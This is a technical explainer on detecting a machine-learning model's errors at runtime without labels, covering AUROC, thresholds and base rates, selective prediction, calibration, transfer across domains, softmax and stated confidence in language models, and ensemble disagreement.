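# Detecting a model's mistakes at runtime when no label is available

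## What it means to detect an error without knowing the right answer

Runtime error detection means trying to identify which of a machine-learning model's outputs are wrong while the model is in use, without the right answers to compare them with. A second piece of software, the error detector, scores how suspicious each output looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Depending on its design, the system may then discard the output, hand the case to a person, or call a slower and better model.

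In 1957 C. Chow worked out when a character-recognition system should decline to name a doubtful character. Most current techniques for detecting errors without a label were developed for perception models, which turn sensor data such as an image into a label or a set of detected objects. Engineers now also want to detect errors in language models, which sometimes state falsehoods, and in agents, which are language models that work through several steps, calling tools and acting on the results.

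*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes failure detection with two functions. A classifier m maps an input x to a class, and a scoring function g maps the same input to a confidence score. The system releases m(x) if g(x) is at least the threshold τ and filters it out otherwise. In the examples below, the score is reversed, so a high score means a suspicious output. Each output also has a failure label, which is 1 if the output differs from the right answer and 0 if it matches. Nobody has that label at runtime, so the detector guesses it from the model's confidence, disagreement between models, consistency checks, the circumstances of the input, or the model's activations (the numbers a network computes in its inner layers).

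Detecting an error accomplishes less than correcting it. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, points out that when a classifier has many classes to choose from, even a very accurate error detector may not improve the classifier's accuracy, because knowing that one label is wrong doesn't show which of the others is right.

### Three kinds of error, and what would settle each

The simplest case is an error in perception. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a network that looks for the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. If the network puts the runway in the wrong place, a person can later mark the true position on the stored image and compare the two, because the image contains all the evidence needed.

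Establishing that a statement is false requires something outside the text to check it against. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, asked language models 1,000 questions from each of six domains and compared the answers with the benchmark's answer key. They counted each mismatch as a hallucination, the field's word for fluent text that is false or unsupported. These labels are only as reliable as the key, and in one of the domains, moral judgement, a "hallucination" is just an answer that disagrees with the benchmark's. A legal memo or a medical summary has no answer key, so somebody has to check it claim by claim.

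Whether an action is unsafe depends on a rule as well as on the facts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. Under a rule allowing two years, the same conduct would be fine. A deployed guard model (a classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs) flagged the case correctly, but it kept flagging it after the experimenters deleted the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. So a detector can agree with the label on a test set while responding to something other than what makes the action wrong. Agents can also fail at a task without breaking any rule, and checking the end state, such as whether the program runs or the booking went through, usually shows whether they failed.

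### Two meanings of "label-free"

Error detectors are often described as needing "no labels", which can mean two things. A detector is label-free at runtime if it scores new outputs without their right answers, though its builders may have used thousands of right answers to train it or set its threshold. All detectors of interest here meet that standard, since a detector would be unnecessary if the right answer were available at runtime. A fully label-free detector needs no right answers at any stage. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that Vaddi and Vaddi describe, comes close. It samples several responses to the same question and treats inconsistency among them as a sign of hallucination, and neither step requires a right answer.

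Setting a detector's threshold tends to require labelled data, even when the detector runs without labels. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tuned thresholds for image monitors on data that recorded whether the network had classified each image correctly. Sadhu and colleagues built their detector from just ten labelled pairs of compliant and violating texts, but they used two more batches of labelled data to choose which layer of the network to read and where to set the threshold.

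Whether an operator needs labels to set the threshold depends on the requirement. Jaeger and colleagues mention two typical ones: filter only 20% of cases, or filter until at most 5% of the remaining outputs are errors. An operator can meet the first by sorting unlabelled cases by score and filtering the worst-scoring 20%, but meeting the second requires someone to count errors.

Monitors described as "unsupervised" can still depend on labels. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for monitors fitted without examples of unsafe inputs. Those monitors still learn from the training set of a network that learned from labels, and for all but one of them the experimenters picked the threshold that scored best against the true answers.

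### Counting pairs, and counting alarms

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct output, with a tie counted as half. Suppose a detector scores five outputs, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and a later check finds two errors among them. The errors scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the correct outputs scored 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing every error with every correct output gives six pairs. The error has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

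AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five would not change it. It also treats the model's errors as fixed. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this distorts comparisons whenever adding a detector requires retraining the model, because a training method that introduces extra, easily detected errors can raise the AUROC while making the whole system worse.

An alarm needs a threshold, which determines both the detection rate, the share of errors that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct (or safe) outputs that do. In the example, with a threshold of 0.85, the detector catches one of the two errors and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches both errors but also flags one of the three correct outputs. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold somebody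 needs.

The share of alarms that point to real errors depends on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 40 errors. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so fewer than a third of its 135 alarms point to a real error. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same detector would give 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, with the same AUROC.

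Error rates vary widely across language-model tests. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, 93% of the answers in the scientific domain were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% (5 of 200) in the commonsense domain. Thresholds tuned where hallucinations were common had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 in other domains where they were common, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors caught. Flagging every answer would score about 0.96 in the scientific domain and about 0.05 in the commonsense one, so much of the detectors' apparent success or failure comes from the base rate of errors. Dang and colleagues had the same problem with images. When they chose thresholds by F1, the resulting monitor rejected every image in the evaluation set in 116 of 864 experiments. They attributed this to the imbalance between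 errors and correct outputs in the tuning data.

Whether frequent false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. Shakarian cites a system for turning mathematical text into equations in which only 48.8% of alarms were right, yet the final accuracy was 87.7%, because each alarm sent the problem to a more powerful language model. A false alarm in that system wastes one call to the model, whereas a false alarm in a landing aircraft may interrupt the pilot, and one in a hospital may use up a specialist's time.

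### Withholding doubtful answers

One common use of a detector is selective prediction, in which the system releases an answer only when the detector's score passes a threshold. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, a classifier of cervical cell images keeps the predictions to which it gives the highest probability and defers the rest. Coverage is the fraction of outputs the system releases, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

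The five outputs from before are enough to draw one. The system releases the least suspicious output first (score 0.2), then the one at 0.3, then the error at 0.4, and so on.

| Outputs released | Errors among them | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% |

An operator who accepts 40% coverage gets no errors in this sample, but requiring an answer every time raises the error rate to two in five. Unlike AUROC, the curve reflects the quality of both the model and the detector, since a model that makes fewer errors has a lower risk at full coverage.

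Researchers disagree about how to summarize the curve in one number. Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under it. Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including Jaeger, argued in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives too much weight to confident errors, the wrong outputs to which a model assigns high probability. In the table, if the least suspicious output had been an error, selective risk would have started at 100%, because that would have been the only output released, and the error would have stayed in the count at every later step. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of released errors by all the outputs the system processes, as in the last column, so that the area becomes the average risk of an undetected failure. This changed the ranking of methods on five of their six data sets, which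 suggests some caution about any ranking of detectors based on a single summary number.

### What error detection is not

Three neighbouring problems use similar scores and similar vocabulary, and a good solution to any of them can be a poor error detector.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy in the long run, so that 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and gives every image 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5 because right and wrong outputs get the same score.

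Real training methods show a milder form of this. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.98 to 5.66 percentage points, while the AUROC for picking out errors went from 0.849 to 0.846. Label smoothing, another popular calibration technique, lowered the AUROC much more on the ten-class version of the collection, from 0.901 to 0.814. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods lower confidence on all examples, which erases some of the difference between easy and hard ones.

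Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input differs from the training data. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs by a factor of two, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct outputs for each incorrect one.

The reverse failure, in which the network makes a mistake on a familiar input, is more dangerous. Guérin and colleagues used their knowledge of where each image came from to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, then counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes absent from the network's training, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary test images. Dario and colleagues distinguish detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors from a third task,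 which is checking that the aircraft is within the operating conditions, such as weather and position, that the designers specified for the system.

Estimating average accuracy on unlabelled data produces one number for a whole data set. Xie, Odonnat and Feofanov (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, compute this number from how strongly one training step on a batch of test data would change the network's final layer. An estimate that a model is right on 90% of 1,000 images would be useful, but it would not identify the 100 wrong ones. Conversely, a detector could rank every error above every correct output without showing how many errors there are.

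*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data under every distribution shift, meaning every way the data in use may differ from the data the model was built on. The same unlabelled inputs are compatible with different error rates, depending on how the relationship between inputs and right answers has changed. If an error detector flagged every error and nothing else under every shift, counting its flags would give the accuracy, so the proof rules out such a detector too. Every error detector therefore relies on some assumption about how the new data resemble the old.

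### Three things that "transfer" can mean

That assumption is most likely to fail when researchers move a technique from one domain to another, such as from images to text or from medicine to law. They then ask whether the signal "transfers", which can mean at least three things.

Method transfer means that a method works in a new domain after someone refits it there. Vaddi and Vaddi test a method that measures how much each neuron in a language model contributes to the network's output, then fits a simple classifier that picks out a small set of neurons whose activity predicts a wrong answer. Fitted separately in each of six domains, on five models, it reached a mean AUROC of 0.783. The method transferred about as well to law (0.796) as to science (0.802), but barely transferred to spotting vulnerable code (0.585).

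A detector transfers if it works unchanged in a domain other than the one it was fitted in. When Vaddi and Vaddi applied each fitted classifier to the five domains it had not been trained on, the mean AUROC fell to 0.563, not far above chance. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical language model BioMistral-7B scored 0.954 on the biomedical question set its training data came from, 0.737 on a sister set from the same source, and 0.499 on multiple-choice questions from another source. Changing the model can reduce performance as much as changing the domain. A pilot study in *CHORD* (2026) moved three kinds of trained hallucination detector between three language models of similar size, and performance dropped to near chance.

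A threshold transfers if it keeps its intended false-alarm rate when applied to a new domain. This can fail even when the detector still partly works there. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a detector on pooled data sources and tested it on a held-out source, repeating this for eleven sources. The mean AUROC was 0.728, against 0.849 for detectors fitted on each source separately. A model that only counts words also reached 0.728, so the signal that transfers may be shallow. But a single threshold fixed across domains gave false-alarm rates between 77% and 94% at the 95% detection setting.

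*ConformalGuard* (2026), which deals with language models that screen messages for phishing and spam, bounds how much a false-alarm guarantee can weaken when the messages change. Suppose a threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α on legitimate messages like those used to set it. If the legitimate messages in use differ from those by ε, the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two populations, the rate can rise to α + ε. With a guarantee of 5% and a shift of 0.10, the limit becomes 15%, but an operator rarely knows ε.

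Guarantees about the error rate among released outputs can also fail when the type of problem changes. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tests a rule for approving the opening steps of a model's reasoning. When fitted and set for 5% risk on arithmetic problems, the rule let through errors at a rate of 14.8% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. Going from GSM8K to arithmetic gave a rate of 5.1%, but the method did not guarantee that result.

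A claim that a signal transfers is therefore nearly uninformative unless we know whether the method, the detector or the threshold transfers. In Vaddi and Vaddi's results, "hallucination neurons transfer to law" is true of the method but mostly false of the detector. The kinds of transfer also differ in how many labels they require. Refitting a trained detector requires right answers from the new domain, and a shortage of right answers is often the reason for wanting a detector. A detector that transfers doesn't need refitting, though its threshold may still have to be reset on fresh data. Threshold transfer is of little use by itself, because an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time keeps its 5% false-alarm rate in every domain but catches only 5% of the errors.

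## The model's own confidence

A classifier can signal a likely error by assigning a low probability to its own answer. Most classifiers already produce this probability, so using it takes no extra training and almost no extra computation. Researchers use it as the baseline for comparing other signals, and few alternatives have clearly beaten it in image classification.

### From raw scores to probabilities

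The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives K positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier that distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes gives a photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the classifier predicts "cat".

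The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, 0.844. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, 3 − 1 = 2. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

The entropy here is about 0.52. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability, and ln 3 (about 1.10) if all three classes were equally likely. A low top probability, a small margin or a high entropy is a reason to suspect that an output is wrong.

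With two classes, the three scores always rank outputs identically, because each depends only on the margin. With more classes they can disagree, but they often don't, so the choice among them tends to matter little. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared top probability and entropy on a ten-class image classifier and found a rank correlation that rounded to 1.000.

### Why confidence ranks errors

Training pushes a classifier to spread its probability across classes on hard inputs. The usual training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right class. This penalty is 4.6 when p is 0.01 but only 0.7 when p is 0.5, so where similar-looking training images have different labels, the network minimizes its average penalty by dividing its probability between those labels. It then also divides its probability on new images of that kind, which it is more likely to misclassify.

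A typical result comes from *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning*, which uses images to grade knee arthritis into five severity classes. The model's mean top probability was 0.931 on correct predictions and 0.642 on incorrect ones.

A model's confidence can help detect errors even when its probabilities are inaccurate. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulated two models that give the same 10,000 answers. The first reports the exact chance that each answer is right. The second squeezes those values into the range from 0.9 to 1, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets a confidence of 0.95. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors because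 they ranked the answers in the same order. Even with exact probabilities, the AUROC was well below 1, since an answer with a 70% chance of being right is sometimes wrong.

Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a classifier after training, leaves the order of outputs almost unchanged for a similar reason. It divides every logit by a single number T, which engineers choose using labelled data. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.844 to 0.629. The predicted class stays the same, and so does the order of outputs by logit margin, because the method divides every margin by T.

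With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of photographs by top probability. A second photograph with logits 3, 1.5 and −5 has a top probability of 0.817, below the first photograph's 0.844. At T = 2, its top probability is 0.671, above the first photograph's 0.629, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the first photograph's third class. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that this reordering can improve error detection a little, but the effect is inherently limited. In their tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap between the networks' ordering and a perfect one largely unchanged.

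Even the improvement in calibration may be lost when the data change. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, temperature scaling brought the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.014–0.022 for three classifiers of diabetic eye disease. On images from an external data set, the gap after scaling was 0.086–0.149, and for one classifier scaling had slightly increased it.

### A baseline that was hard to beat

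Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established maximum softmax probability as a baseline for later methods to improve on. They showed that correctly classified examples tend to get higher values than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, and proposed standard tasks and measures for later work.

Many later papers reported that it had, but they usually compared each method with only a few others on a narrow range of data. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields in one benchmark. They used six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tumour tissue and house numbers, and tested the scores on both ordinary test images and several kinds of distribution shift. Some of the shifted images showed new subclasses of a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed. Others had one of 15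 kinds of corruption at five intensities, or came from classes absent from training.

The comparison included three scores that require special training. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier to produce a "reservation" score along with its answer, and a method by DeVries and Taylor trains a separate confidence output. The comparison also included Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. The table gives some of the results for a convolutional network, an older standard design for image classifiers. Each figure is the area under the risk-coverage curve as a percentage, and lower is better.

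| Score | Wildlife | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, new subclasses | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.2 | 7.0 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| The same with Monte Carlo dropout | 5.3 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 0.7 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 7.3 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
| Deep Gamblers reservation score | 10.1 | 9.0 | 37.6 | 0.4 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 3.4 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. The baseline includes both the plain softmax score and its dropout average, which was often better. However, ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers beat the baseline on ordinary tumour images, although results on that collection varied a lot between training runs. Some scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs also tended to do better than softmax scores on images from entirely new classes.

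The benchmark also revealed a rounding problem that had been lowering the baseline's scores. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which can't distinguish 0.999999998 from 1. Logit margins of 20 and 25 therefore both give a top probability of exactly 1, and the two predictions can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network that tends to give very high probabilities, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64. Some methods reported to beat softmax confidence may have done so because of rounding. Engineers can avoid the problem by using 64-bit numbers or applying a temperature before the softmax.

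Medical images gave a similar result. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six collections, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and photographs of the retina. They trained the compared models with the same regularisation (measures that stop a network from memorising its training data), because a difference in regularisation could make one score look better than another. None of the other scores consistently beat the softmax baseline, and repeating most of the comparison on two more network designs did not change this. Detection was well above chance on every collection, with AUROCs over 0.75. But at a false-alarm rate of 20%, the detectors still missed a large share of the errors on most collections, which is a poor result for a hospital that wants to send only the doubtful cases to a doctor.

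### What recent work has added

Work in 2025 and 2026 has improved slightly on softmax confidence, mostly by combining it with another signal. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) adds a measure of how typical an image's activations are of the class the network predicted. The paper tests the combination on five networks, each under 77 distribution shifts. Its AUROC matched or beat that of maximum softmax probability in 379 of the 385 cases and was at most 0.0002 lower in the other six.

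The gains were consistent but small. Averaged over the shifts, AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on a vision transformer, from 0.8531 to 0.8576 on a modern convolutional network, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on a weaker one. The combination helps most where softmax confidence is worst. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same transformer that differed only in their final training. AUROC rose by 0.0042 on the version with the poorer softmax ranking and by 0.0008 on the other.

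Adding a second signal can also make error detection worse, as it did in *ShiftGuard* when a measure of distance from the training data was combined with confidence and entropy. That result came from a single run on one small network. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that many rival scores use the same logits as softmax confidence, and that careful evaluations rarely found an elaborate score that outperformed the simple ones. Checking whether an answer stays the same under small changes has also often worked less well than softmax confidence.

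The 2022 finding still mostly holds for image classifiers. An operator can now expect a combined score to do slightly better than softmax confidence alone, but can't expect it to solve the problem of a classifier that makes errors with high confidence.

### Confident errors

A confidence threshold lets through confident errors, which are wrong outputs with high probability. Raising the threshold doesn't help much if these errors score as high as correct outputs.

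Two models can fail on the same kind of input with very different confidence. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared three networks that mark tumours in liver scans. In the scans where they failed completely, two of the networks had mean top probabilities between 0.41 and 0.46, while the third, a transformer, had about 0.98. On one collection, a median of 24.5% of the tumour volume the transformer marked lay outside the liver, compared with 0.3% for the others. Flagging scans with a mean top probability below 0.6 would catch the typical complete failure of the first two networks but miss that of the transformer.

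Shin and Kim offer a geometric explanation of why softmax confidence misses such errors. Their main network describes each image with 768 numbers before the final layer, and the top probability condenses these into one. Near any given image, the 768 numbers can shift slightly in 767 of 768 independent directions without changing the confidence, to a first approximation. But this is true of any single smooth score, so it shows only that information is lost, not that the lost information would reveal errors. Their experiments are better evidence that it would. They also show that the second signal, too, misses the error when an image of one class produces activations typical of another.

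A detector that flags low-confidence outputs can have a fairly good AUROC and still miss many confident errors. Suppose 60% of a model's errors have lower confidence than every correct output, while the other 40% have the same spread of confidence as the correct outputs. An error in the first group always ranks below a randomly chosen correct output, and an error in the second does so half the time on average, so the AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches all of the first group but only 5% of the second, or 62% of all errors. Catching 90% of the errors would require flagging 75% of the correct outputs.

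### The probability of a sentence

A language model is also a classifier of a kind. It writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step a softmax gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these step probabilities:

P(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

An answer's sequence probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36. Longer answers tend to score lower because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. A 20-token answer with 0.95 at every step also scores about 0.36, even though no single step was doubtful. If long answers in a test are also wrong more often, the score will appear to detect errors even if it mostly measures length.

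Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms before exponentiating:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (ln p_1 + … + ln p_n)) = P(y | x)^(−1/n)

Here p_t is the probability of the t-th token. The three-token answer has a perplexity of 1.41 and the 20-token answer has 1.05, where 1 would mean that every token had probability 1. Averaging over tokens can hide a doubtful fact. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a year to which the model gave a probability of 0.2, while the other 19 tokens had 0.99. Its perplexity is 1.09, slightly lower than the 1.11 of a sentence with 0.9 at every token. A reader checking for errors would still want the first sentence flagged, because the model was unsure of the year.

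A language model's token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, because the same answer can be phrased in many ways. An image classifier has a single output for "cat", but a language model asked for the capital of France might give a probability of 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "The capital is Paris". These add up to 0.9 for the right answer, but whichever phrasing the model writes scores at most 0.4. A less certain answer could score higher if it had only one natural phrasing.

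Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe the same difficulty more generally. Vague prompts, random sampling of tokens and ambiguous meanings all affect the measured uncertainty at once, especially when a question has several valid answers. They conclude that existing measures don't capture the variety of meaning and wording in longer texts. The strong results from image classification may therefore not carry over to language models. Both use a softmax, but a language model's softmax ranks possible next tokens, and a likely token can be part of a false statement.

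### Asking the model

The P(True) method gets around the wording problem by asking a true-or-false question. The operator shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model gives to "true". However the answer is phrased, the model chooses between the same two options. The method needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The operator can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any model that follows instructions, including an agent reporting on a task it has just finished.

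The confidence percentages that models state can work surprisingly well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 100 trivia questions, using models from two families. Confidence stated along with the answer had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 after the experimenters corrected mistakes in the benchmark's answers. Agreement among repeated answers had much lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

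These figures rest on very few errors, nine for one model and eight for the other. Each of the nine errors accounts for a ninth of the AUROC, so a single confident error could lower it by up to 0.11. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent but differently worded prompts, the stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8 flipped. In an exploratory check of 100 claims from biographies, confidence was only modestly higher for supported claims than for contradicted ones, so success on short trivia answers may not carry over to longer texts.

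Some models report almost the same confidence for every answer. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports near-constant confidence from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. A constant score can't rank answers, and a threshold on it releases either every answer or none. Rescaling the scores afterwards can't help, because answers with equal scores would still have equal scores.

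### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Engineers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and then examined what the models had learned. The researchers used multiple-choice questions with four or ten options, covering academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic.

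The format let them calculate two quantities exactly. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Its output consistency measured how concentrated its probability was on a few options, whichever they were:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy over the M options, so the value is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all are equally likely. The photograph with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 scores about 0.52.

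The experimenters added a small set of trainable weights to each model, along with a probe that reads one number from the model's final activations. They trained both to predict the model's accuracy on a question before it answered. They also kept whole topics out of the training set for testing, such as ophthalmology, physiology and skin for the models trained on medical questions.

Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a mean correlation of 0.04. Meyer and colleagues got strong results, but under very different conditions. Yax and colleagues asked small models, some never tuned to follow instructions, to give a percentage before answering harder questions. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics, and the correlation improved for every model and data set.

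Predictions for individual questions suggest that, despite the average of 0.73, the models had not learned to recognise many of their mistakes. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence on medical test questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high when the model consistently chose the right option, and often also when it consistently chose a wrong one. It never fell below 25%, the chance level with four options, although the model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions.

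On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and confidence correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), probably because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The experimenters had held out easy multiplication but trained the models on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction. When the arithmetic-trained models answered academic or medical questions, their confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy.

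The order of learning fits this account. Confidence began to track consistency early in training and came to match the model's accuracy on the training questions only later. For academic and medical subjects, it never came to match accuracy on the test topics. The models seem to have learned a general signal first and then facts about their own performance on particular kinds of question.

The probe may have merely copied the answer probabilities, since it sat at the end of the network, where they are easy to read. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and this difference largely disappeared. So a probe can already read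 how concentrated the answers are well before the final layer.

A score that follows consistency rather than accuracy can't distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers, however well it separates firm answers from hesitant ones. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief, learned from inaccurate text, as firmly as a true one, and that such errors may not be detectable from inside the model.

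That suggestion goes further than the experiment, which tested small models on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. On questions similar to the training data, the trained confidence did distinguish firm wrong answers from firm right ones, but it had learned to do so from the right answers to very similar questions, which an operator may not have. Only its ability to measure consistency transferred to new subjects, and how useful that is depends on how often firm answers there are correct.

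## Disagreement between different models

When a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, its confidence won't reveal the mistake, but a second model's answer might. If the second model answers correctly, the two disagree, and an operator can see that without a label. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that both models make, so it is less useful the more often they make the same mistakes.

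### Deep ensembles

In perception, the standard version is the deep ensemble. Engineers train several networks, often five, on the same data but from different random starting weights. The networks are about equally accurate but make some different mistakes. At runtime, every network processes the image, and the system averages their probabilities for each class and uses the highest average as its confidence.

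Suppose one network gives an image a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and 0.1 of showing a dog, while another gives the reverse. Both are confident, but their average is 0.5 for each class, so a confidence threshold would flag the image. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* points out that averaging suppresses confident errors that only one member of the ensemble makes.

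Engineers can also measure the spread between M networks directly. They take the entropy of the averaged probabilities and subtract the average entropy of the individual networks:

spread = H((p_1 + … + p_M) / M) − (H(p_1) + … + H(p_M)) / M

In the example, the spread is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both networks had given 0.5 to each class, the averaged probabilities would have been the same, but the spread would have been zero. Spread therefore misses errors on ambiguous images that leave every network equally unsure, whereas the averaged confidence is low both when the networks disagree in this way and when they are all unsure.

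### Why the errors must not coincide

Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 items wrong, and a detector flags every item on which their answers differ. If the errors are independent, the second model correctly answers about 90% of the items the first gets wrong, so the detector flags about nine of the first model's 10 errors. If the second model instead gives the same wrong answer on six of those items, the detector flags only the other four.

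The second model's other errors cause false alarms, about nine in the first case and four in the second. Half of the alarms are false in both cases, because disagreement between two equally accurate models doesn't show which one is wrong. The detector misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer, since two different wrong answers still raise an alarm.

### How much ensembles add in perception

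In the medical comparison by Bernhardt and colleagues, ensembles of three networks classified better than single networks on all six collections. Accuracy rose from 0.902 to 0.921 on abdominal scans, for example, and from 0.663 to 0.682 on kidney cells. But the ensembles were among the scores that did not consistently beat softmax confidence at detecting the remaining errors.

Other comparisons are more favourable to ensembles. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Rabanser and Papernot, ensembles of five networks came closer to a perfect ordering of the outputs than the other three methods, which included plain softmax confidence. In *SDE-Net* (2020), an ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.943 to 0.975 on handwritten digits and from 0.901 to 0.910 on house numbers.

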